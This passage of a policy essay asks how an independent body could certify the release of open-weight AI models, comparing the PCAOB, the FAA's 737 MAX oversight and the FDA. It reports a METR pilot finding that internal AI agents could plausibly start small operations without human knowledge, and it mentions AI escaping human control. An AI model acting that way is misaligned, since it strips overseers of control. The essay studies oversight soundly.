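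Inspection could help where penalties can't, because attacks are hard to trace to a certifier's approval. PCAOB inspectors review audit files to check whether the auditor had enough evidence, without waiting for the audited company to fail. An inspector could check the evidence behind a readiness certificate in the same way, even if no attack was ever traced to the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes regular audits of the leading AI companies, recommends creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit work, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Its contributors came from many organisations, including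 evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research that might do some of the audit work.

The PCAOB can check an audit file against settled standards, but nobody has written a standard for how much evidence about hospitals' patching, for example, is enough to call society ready. The proposal wouldn't supply one, because it covers companies' safety and security practices, not the state of the world's defences. Until one exists, an inspector could check that a certifier followed its own method but not that the method was strict enough. The SEC's oversight of rating agencies has the same limit.

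Inspection would also be less reliable for AI certifiers because they would issue few verdicts. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. Suppose that 30% of a certifier's verdicts rest on too little evidence. If it issues five a year and an inspector examines all of them, the inspector will still find no poorly supported verdicts in 17% of years. With 64 verdicts, that would practically never happen. For the same reason, limits on how long a partner can serve before rotating should probably be set in decisions instead of years.

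The biggest difference is that financial audits recur. An auditor who misses something this year may find it next year, and the company can correct its published accounts. The PCAOB published its latest inspection results long after the firms had signed their audit opinions. That delay is tolerable for accounts, but results that late would be useless for model weights that people have already downloaded. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. A lapse could trigger a new review or a shutdown of a closed model, but for an open-weight model it helps only before publication, for instance by cancelling a certificate if the developer waits six months and attackers' tools improve in the meantime. An inspector would therefore have to examine the certifier's file before the release, which the PCAOB doesn't do, and each week of checking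 would add to the harm from delay.

Government approval of the standards would give the new body authority, but it would also create the kind of dependence that has weakened the PCAOB. A law protecting the body's leaders from dismissal might not survive in court. The original Act let the SEC remove PCAOB board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will. An American overseer of AI auditors with the same structure would be just as vulnerable to pressure from a government that wanted a particular model released.

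## Relying on evidence the developer supplies

An inspector reviewing a certifier's file can judge whether its evidence supports the verdict, but can't easily tell what the developer left out. Only the developer has the unreleased model, its training records and the staff who built it. Even a certifier that took no money from developers would need their cooperation, which gives developers several kinds of influence over the verdict.

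| What the developer controls | How the verdict could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The choice of tests | Nobody looks for a danger the developer hasn't thought of |
| The running of tests | The developer repeats a test and reports the result it likes best |
| Access | The evaluator never sees the document or model version that matters |
| Publication | The evaluator sees the evidence, but nobody else can check the conclusion |
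| Future access | The evaluator softens its report so that the developer will invite it back |

### Choosing the tests and reporting the best result

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who confirm a developer's own tests from evaluators who bring their own methods. It suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But the developer usually judges that distance using its own tests, so a developer that underestimates its model may also get a lighter outside check. The Forum's members also decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

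A developer that runs its own tests can run many and publish the results of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They found that a few large companies could test private versions of a model there and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its open-weight model Llama 4.

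If all 27 versions had been equally good and their scores differed only by random error with standard deviation σ, the best score would have been about 2.0σ too high on average. The versions presumably did differ in quality, so some of the winner's advantage was probably real. The site's operators also objected that people keep voting on a model after its release, which gradually corrects a score that was too high by luck. A safety test done before an irreversible release is not corrected in this way.

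Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that the company had tuned for conversation. The weights Meta published ranked far lower when the site tested them. A certifier could easily rule out this kind of substitution by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight files it tested. Anyone who downloaded the model could then check that their files matched it.

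When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score. Suppose such a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time. A developer that runs it once on a dangerous model has a 20% chance of a reassuring result, but one that runs it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one, if the errors are independent. It could then publish only that result without saying anything false. To prevent this, a certifier could require developers to register each test before running it, as drug companies register trials.

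### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the manufacturer's own staff do part of the certifying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) traces how Boeing and the FAA handled MCAS under this arrangement. MCAS was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

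In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the authorised employees knew about the test but didn't report it to the FAA. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered felt undue pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

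Delegation is defensible because the FAA can't hire enough engineers to check everything itself, and flying became extremely safe during the decades when it delegated heavily. But with the 737 MAX, the people best placed to warn the FAA worked for Boeing, which wanted its approval, and FAA officials' knowledge of the design went out of date when Boeing changed it. A readiness certifier's knowledge would go out of date in the same way if a developer kept training its model after the tests. The certifier also might not be able to withdraw a released model, whereas regulators could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash.

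In 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and banned them from interfering with employees authorised to act for the FAA. Embedding evaluators in AI developers is an attempt at the reverse, giving outsiders the access an employee has.

### How much an evaluator gets to see

Outside evaluators have often had very little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access.

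| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See all internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

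Deeper access helps evaluators find dangers they would otherwise miss. It can also help the developer, because an evaluator with more time and context is less likely to raise a false alarm. But it takes up staff time and increases the risk of leaks, including by evaluators who work for several companies and share what they learn at one with another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

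A readiness certifier would need AL3 under these criteria, since the release would depend on its verdict. An open-weight developer has a weaker case than a closed one for withholding its weights from the certifier. It plans to publish them in a few weeks anyway, so it loses little by sharing them early, provided that the certifier keeps them secure if it refuses the release. The developer might still want to protect its training data and methods, which would remain secret even after the release.

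Access alone doesn't make an evaluation useful, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator with a company laptop may not know which documents to ask for, or may see a convincing result but be unable to reproduce it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

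### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's AI research and development had sped up, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

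*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

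METR published the result on 5 November. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have been surprising. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's main analysis of the index gave 1.9 times the old rate, and other reasonable choices gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

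METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

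Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. This reason is plausible, since details of how a company sped up its research could well help a competitor do the same. But an outsider can't judge whether it justifies any particular redaction, and the removed details would also show how fast Anthropic is moving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

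### The private report and the public one

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so it could compare what Anthropic told evaluators with what it told the public. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

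The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

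The public wording may have been accurate, but it fits speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.97 equally well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A readiness certifier would face the same difficulty whenever a result was close to a limit, because a developer could choose a true description that made the margin look comfortable.

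### Oversight, or a verdict on trust

METR's work at Anthropic looks like real oversight in some respects. METR published a conclusion that went further than Anthropic's public position and told readers how much evidence was missing. It had also criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review that found inadequate evidence for the argument, in Anthropic's February Risk Report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The review objected to a staff survey with a small sample, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

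METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence had appeared since the model's release that it couldn't automate research in key fields. This evidence came from METR's own evaluations and from the lack of public reports of the model automating any such field. An outsider could check much of that reasoning, whereas in November most of the best evidence was secret.

Gyges (2026) says flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges thinks that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, partly because of its staff's social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses. Anthropic could also take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment, which weakens the charge that METR defers to Anthropic. But the assessment doesn't affect the point about authority, because METR could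 only publish its disagreement.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so even an honest evaluator has little to check a developer's claims against. There are no settled methods for measuring readiness either, and if the evidence behind the first few verdicts stayed secret, other researchers couldn't use it to work out what a good verdict requires.

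If a certifier keeps its evidence secret, readers can't tell how likely it is to approve a release when society isn't ready, so they don't know how much to trust its approval. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that society is ready, and the certifier always approves when it is. If the certifier would also approve 10% of the time when society isn't ready, its approval should raise the reader's confidence to 98%. If it would approve 50% of the time, the reader should be only 89% confident, which is below the 90% that justified release in the earlier example.

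Anthropic has agreed to narrower redaction rights for METR's embedded team, but the assessment published in November still fell under the broader ones. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for the team's six researchers, who have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

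That last right is valuable, but METR hasn't always been able to exercise it. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. In a separate review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report on sabotage risk, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR still has nobody to appeal to when it objects to a redaction.

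Anthropic tried another check on its August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft omitted, misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes, and its review began by disclosing that, as a Claude model, it had a conflict of interest. This kind of check may well catch careless mistakes, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained the model and chose what to do with its answer. A certification law could instead let a judge or an agreed expert read the unredacted report and rule on disputed redactions.

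### Staying on good terms

METR has been unusually open about how the need for future access affects its work. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies provided their most capable internal models and confidential information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

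METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains the concessions behind this result. Any participant could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. METR contested redactions only when they seemed important enough. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says it allowed silent withdrawal and set a high bar for contesting redactions partly because it needed good relationships with the companies.

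Each of these choices is defensible, and without the silent exit some companies might have refused to take part. The pilot also gave companies no right to approve the final report, though METR had accepted that condition in some earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions. But a report that leaves out weak criticisms of a company and keeps weak praise will be slanted, even if every sentence in it is true. A certifier with a legal right to information would have less need to be tactful, because its access wouldn't depend on the developer inviting it back.

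Evaluators also rely on individual employees, because internal documents are often hard to interpret without help from the people who wrote them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

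The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

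OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping staff from passing on secrets, and the two accounts don't establish what the researchers shared or whether they were allowed to share it. The effect on evaluators may be the same whoever is right, because employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, and evaluators won't know what they weren't told. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. A certifier would need a firmer guarantee, such as a contract that lists the few forbidden subjects and lets the certifier halt its review if the developer punishes anyone for a permitted conversation.

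### When the evidence belongs to a competitor

A developer that wants to release a model's weights has only part of the evidence on whether society is ready. Closed developers know much more about the world's defences. They can see how people try to misuse their models, and they hear what defenders with early access have found and how quickly it is fixed. An open-weight developer sees little of this because its models run on other people's machines. A certifier would therefore have to ask for evidence from the applicant's competitors, whose closed models a free rival could undercut.

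Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found with AI is a good example of evidence supplied by a developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

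That could mean that defences are nowhere near ready. It could also mean that most of the reports were recent, that maintainers fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, or that many flaws were too minor to be urgent. The age of the reports alone makes a large difference. Suppose reports arrive steadily over T months and each takes m months to fix on average, with exponential waiting times. The share fixed by the end is then

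1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

If the reports had arrived steadily over the seven months since Project Glasswing began, a share of 4.3% would imply an average repair time of about 6.6 years. If they had all arrived in the last month, it would imply just under a year. With Commey's baseline numbers and a half-year window, giving defenders a head start would work about 6% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second. A certifier would need the date and severity of every report to choose between these figures, and could reach a very misleading verdict from totals alone.

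Anthropic could make society look unready for a rival's model without falsifying anything, by answering questions about unfixed flaws promptly and questions about successful defence slowly. But Project Glasswing is supposed to help defenders, so a low repair rate reflects badly on Anthropic too. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep some details private, since a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

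Secrecy would be especially awkward if the certifier refused an open-weight release because of evidence supplied by a closed developer. The open-weight developer would want to see that evidence, and the closed developer would want to hide it from that competitor more than from anyone else. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment, that the details could speed up other developers, would fully apply. Courts sometimes handle such disputes by letting a party's outside lawyers and experts see a rival's secrets if they don't share them with their client. A certifier could do the same, though a small developer might struggle to pay for suitable experts.

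A certifier could also collect some of the evidence itself. It could ask software maintainers how long repairs take, and check a random sample of hospitals to see which updates they have installed. This would be slow and expensive, and it wouldn't reveal how often closed models' safeguards stop an attack. But it would let the certifier compare closed developers' figures with its own evidence. VulnCheck could criticise the repair rate only because Anthropic had published the ledger. If Anthropic had shown it to an embedded evaluator and redacted the numbers, the public would have had to trust the evaluator.

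## Drug regulation: judging a product on its maker's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on companies' evidence about as heavily as an AI certifier would. It decides whether a company may sell a new drug, but it doesn't test drugs itself. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors, explains that the agency reviews full reports of clinical studies. The drug's maker has usually designed, run and paid for those studies. Since 1962, when Congress first required companies to prove that their drugs work, the FDA has developed several ways to check evidence from companies with a stake in the result.

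### How the FDA checks a company's trials

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the US, it must send the FDA the trial's protocol, which sets out who will take part, what dose they will get and which outcome will count. The FDA has 30 days to object. Before the large final trials, the company and the agency normally meet to settle the design, and the company can ask for a written agreement on it. Choosing the main outcome in advance stops a company from measuring ten things and reporting only the one that improved.

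The FDA also learns from these early filings which trials exist, and a company that wants approval must submit information on all of them. Public registration came later. Medical journals began to require it in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report the results of many trials.

A drug company's application for approval includes data on each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis and try others, such as one that counts patients who dropped out as failures. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' records with the data in the application. For difficult decisions, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow the committee's vote.

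After approval, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. The FDA can then add warnings, demand more trials, restrict who may prescribe the drug or push the company to withdraw it. The emergency doctors' guide describes the reporting system as underdeveloped, so this check is probably the weakest.

### Trials that never reached the journals

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The counts in the table come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such comparisons.

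| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article reported success | Journal article agreed there was no clear success | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA saw 38 in 74 (51%). The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

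Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as before.

One of the four, vilazodone, shows the limits of giving a regulator every trial result. The FDA had seven trials of the drug, two positive and five negative, and only the positive ones reached a journal. The FDA still approved it in 2011, because at the time it normally looked for two convincing trials and didn't rule a drug out over failed ones. This policy was defensible, since antidepressant trials often fail even when the drug works. But suppose a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing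 a benefit by luck. If the company runs two trials, both will succeed about once in 1,600 attempts. If it runs seven, at least two will succeed about once in 83. A readiness certifier would therefore need a rule for weighing bad results, as well as one requiring developers to hand them over.

The public doesn't automatically see what the regulator sees, either. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers used freedom of information law to get the FDA's reviews of six antidepressants. The FDA's disclosure left out the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat the placebo.

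This pattern extends beyond antidepressants. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, which pooled 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials in total. Trials with industry sponsors reported favourable results 27% more often than other trials, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review also found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, but that difference was no longer clear by 2017.

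The sponsored trials scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. But sponsors can gain an advantage before the trial, by choosing a weak comparison drug or a flattering outcome to measure, or afterwards, by choosing what to publish. Another, more innocent explanation is that companies pay for big trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work.

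### Who pays for the review

Taxpayers alone funded drug reviews until 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million from Congress on reviewing drugs, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Companies therefore paid about 77% of the cost, up from about half in 2008.

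Unlike a bond issuer, a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, and no single verdict affects the FDA's income much. A legal formula sets the total fee revenue for each year by adjusting the previous year's amount for inflation, hiring, workload and a cash reserve. Annual fees on drugs already approved are meant to supply 80% of the total, and application fees the other 20%. An application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the 2027 financial year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company owes this fee when it applies, whatever the verdict, and it amounts to about 0.3% of that year's base revenue of $1.5 billion. Each approval adds a product subject to the annual fee, but because the formula fixes the total, this mostly lowers the fee on every other product.

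The law also prevents fees from completely replacing taxes. The FDA may collect fees only if it spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. For 2025 that minimum was $288 million. A readiness certifier funded by AI developers could have a similar minimum of public funding, which would give it some income the developers couldn't threaten.

The industry exerts its influence through the terms of the programme. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes user fees as five-year negotiated agreements that pair money with performance goals. The biotechnology industry group BIO (2026) points out that the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees if Congress doesn't renew the current agreement before it expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published its proposed goals for the next five years in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber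 Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) endorses several of them, including earlier feedback on a drug's label and an outside assessment of how the FDA handles first reviews.

The companies the FDA judges help set the goals for its reviewers, though this doesn't oblige the agency to approve anything. Those goals are largely about speed and communication, perhaps because nobody can count wrong approvals until years later.

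### Approvals just before a deadline

Under the agreement in force in 2008, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of drug applications within 10 months, or within six months for drugs it considered a priority. That year, Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. They reported that 14% of these drugs later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

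The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter counted only 88 such approvals out of 314, so the two sides evidently classified drugs differently.

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". He released his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs and 5% of the other 226, or roughly 13 drugs and 11. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group's count, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to less than four, so the dispute over a handful of labels mattered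 to the result.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer study, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems later. It suggests that the FDA hurries the last stage of a review, when it settles the warnings and the risk management plan. This explanation fits the incentives, because people notice a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

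Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contain clear errors and omit obvious alternative explanations, and that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant after correcting for both. Both sides had something to defend, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter had published the finding. The effect seems plausible but unproven.

A readiness certifier would need deadlines too, since otherwise it could block a release indefinitely without having to justify a refusal. The certifier could reduce the risk of hasty approvals by pausing the deadline whenever a developer submits evidence late or changes the model. The law should also state that a missed deadline doesn't count as approval.

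### Advisers and reviewers with something to gain

Many members of the FDA's advisory committees have worked for drug companies, because the companies and the FDA want advice from the same specialists. Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour of members without ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties sided with the company half the time, these two groups would do so about 60% and 83% of the time.

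Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. Perhaps mixed loyalties cancel out, or perhaps companies give exclusive positions to experts who already like their drugs. The evidence for bias is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that expertise explained votes better than money did. Conflicts were only weakly linked to votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval.

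These rules and studies mostly concern scientists, but committees also include patient and consumer representatives. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives who are active in groups that drug companies help to fund. An AI certifier that invited civil society representatives onto a panel would also have to ask who funded their groups.

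The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees, but studies differ on which is more cautious when they disagree. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes the FDA as usually more cautious. But *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, concludes that the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The FDA also consulted them less often over that period.

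FDA reviewers may hope to work for a drug company one day. Bien and Prasad (2016) used LinkedIn and other public records to follow 55 people who reviewed blood and cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Business Insider reported that the researchers couldn't trace another eight, so the number could be higher.

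Prasad worried that the prospect of such a job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable", as he told *The Scientist* in a Q&A. The study found no impropriety and didn't test whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient than those who stayed. A cancer specialist who leaves the FDA also has few other employers to choose from.

### Aduhelm

Biogen developed Aduhelm, an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brain, to treat Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials with the same design because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After analysing data that arrived later, Biogen announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

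FDA staff and Biogen worked closely to interpret the data and wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. An FDA statistician disagreed with the favourable reading in a separate review. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, but for a different reason. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but requires the company to prove the benefit afterwards. For Aduhelm, that measurement was the fall in amyloid. FDA officials had told the committee that they weren't using amyloid in this way, so its members never voted on the argument that decided the case, and three of them resigned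 after the approval.

Two US House committees investigated and reported in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". They cited at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over 12 months, and faulted the FDA for not documenting all its contacts. The FDA answered that talking to companies often is its job.

That answer is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can agree on a protocol without talking. The FDA's staff may also have sincerely believed in the drug. Patient groups wanted it, and a similar antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, so the theory behind the approval wasn't absurd. It is therefore hard to call the case capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The clearer fault is that officials who had helped Biogen interpret its results then judged that interpretation. Moore and colleagues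 would expect them to find it convincing. A readiness certifier could have one team advise the developer on its tests and a separate team write the verdict.

Other institutions limited the consequences of the approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, few people took the drug, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Insurers could not limit the use of an open-weight model in this way, because people can use one without insurance coverage.

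### The FDA in 2026

User fees have not protected the FDA from government staff cuts. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA positions, affecting more than one in six employees, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The same article reports that the division that answered safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least three quarters of its staff. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

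During the 2025 financial year, the FDA's drug centre filled one of the four reviewer posts meant to deal with a growing workload. Lack of fee income wasn't the obstacle, because the agency's unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million that year.

The FDA has no permanent commissioner. Marty Makary resigned from the post in May 2026. In August, President Trump chose Heidi Overton, a White House aide, to succeed him, but the White House withdrew her nomination in November. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Sara Brenner is replacing him, her second time as acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts think the FDA will now go without a full-time chief for the rest of Trump's term.

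Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026) goes further and accuses the administration of tying certain approvals to political considerations. The accusation comes from an opinion piece, not an inquiry. But in 2025 the FDA did begin to offer reviews of one to two months for drugs that served national priorities, which included lower prices. That may be good health policy, but a drug's price is not evidence of its safety.

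### The case that the FDA is too slow

Many economists have the opposite complaint. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the US because an FDA reviewer had held up its approval. In 1973 Sam Peltzman concluded that the law had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving drug safety, leaving patients worse off overall. A year later Wardell described a "drug lag" between the US and other developed countries. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* presents both studies as evidence that delaying new drugs causes deaths.

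The usual explanation is that the FDA is blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for holding back a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified through their prescriptions, and Congress holds hearings, but no one can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved. The FDA would then wait for more certainty than the public would want, like the overcautious agency in the earlier model of a certifier's incentives.

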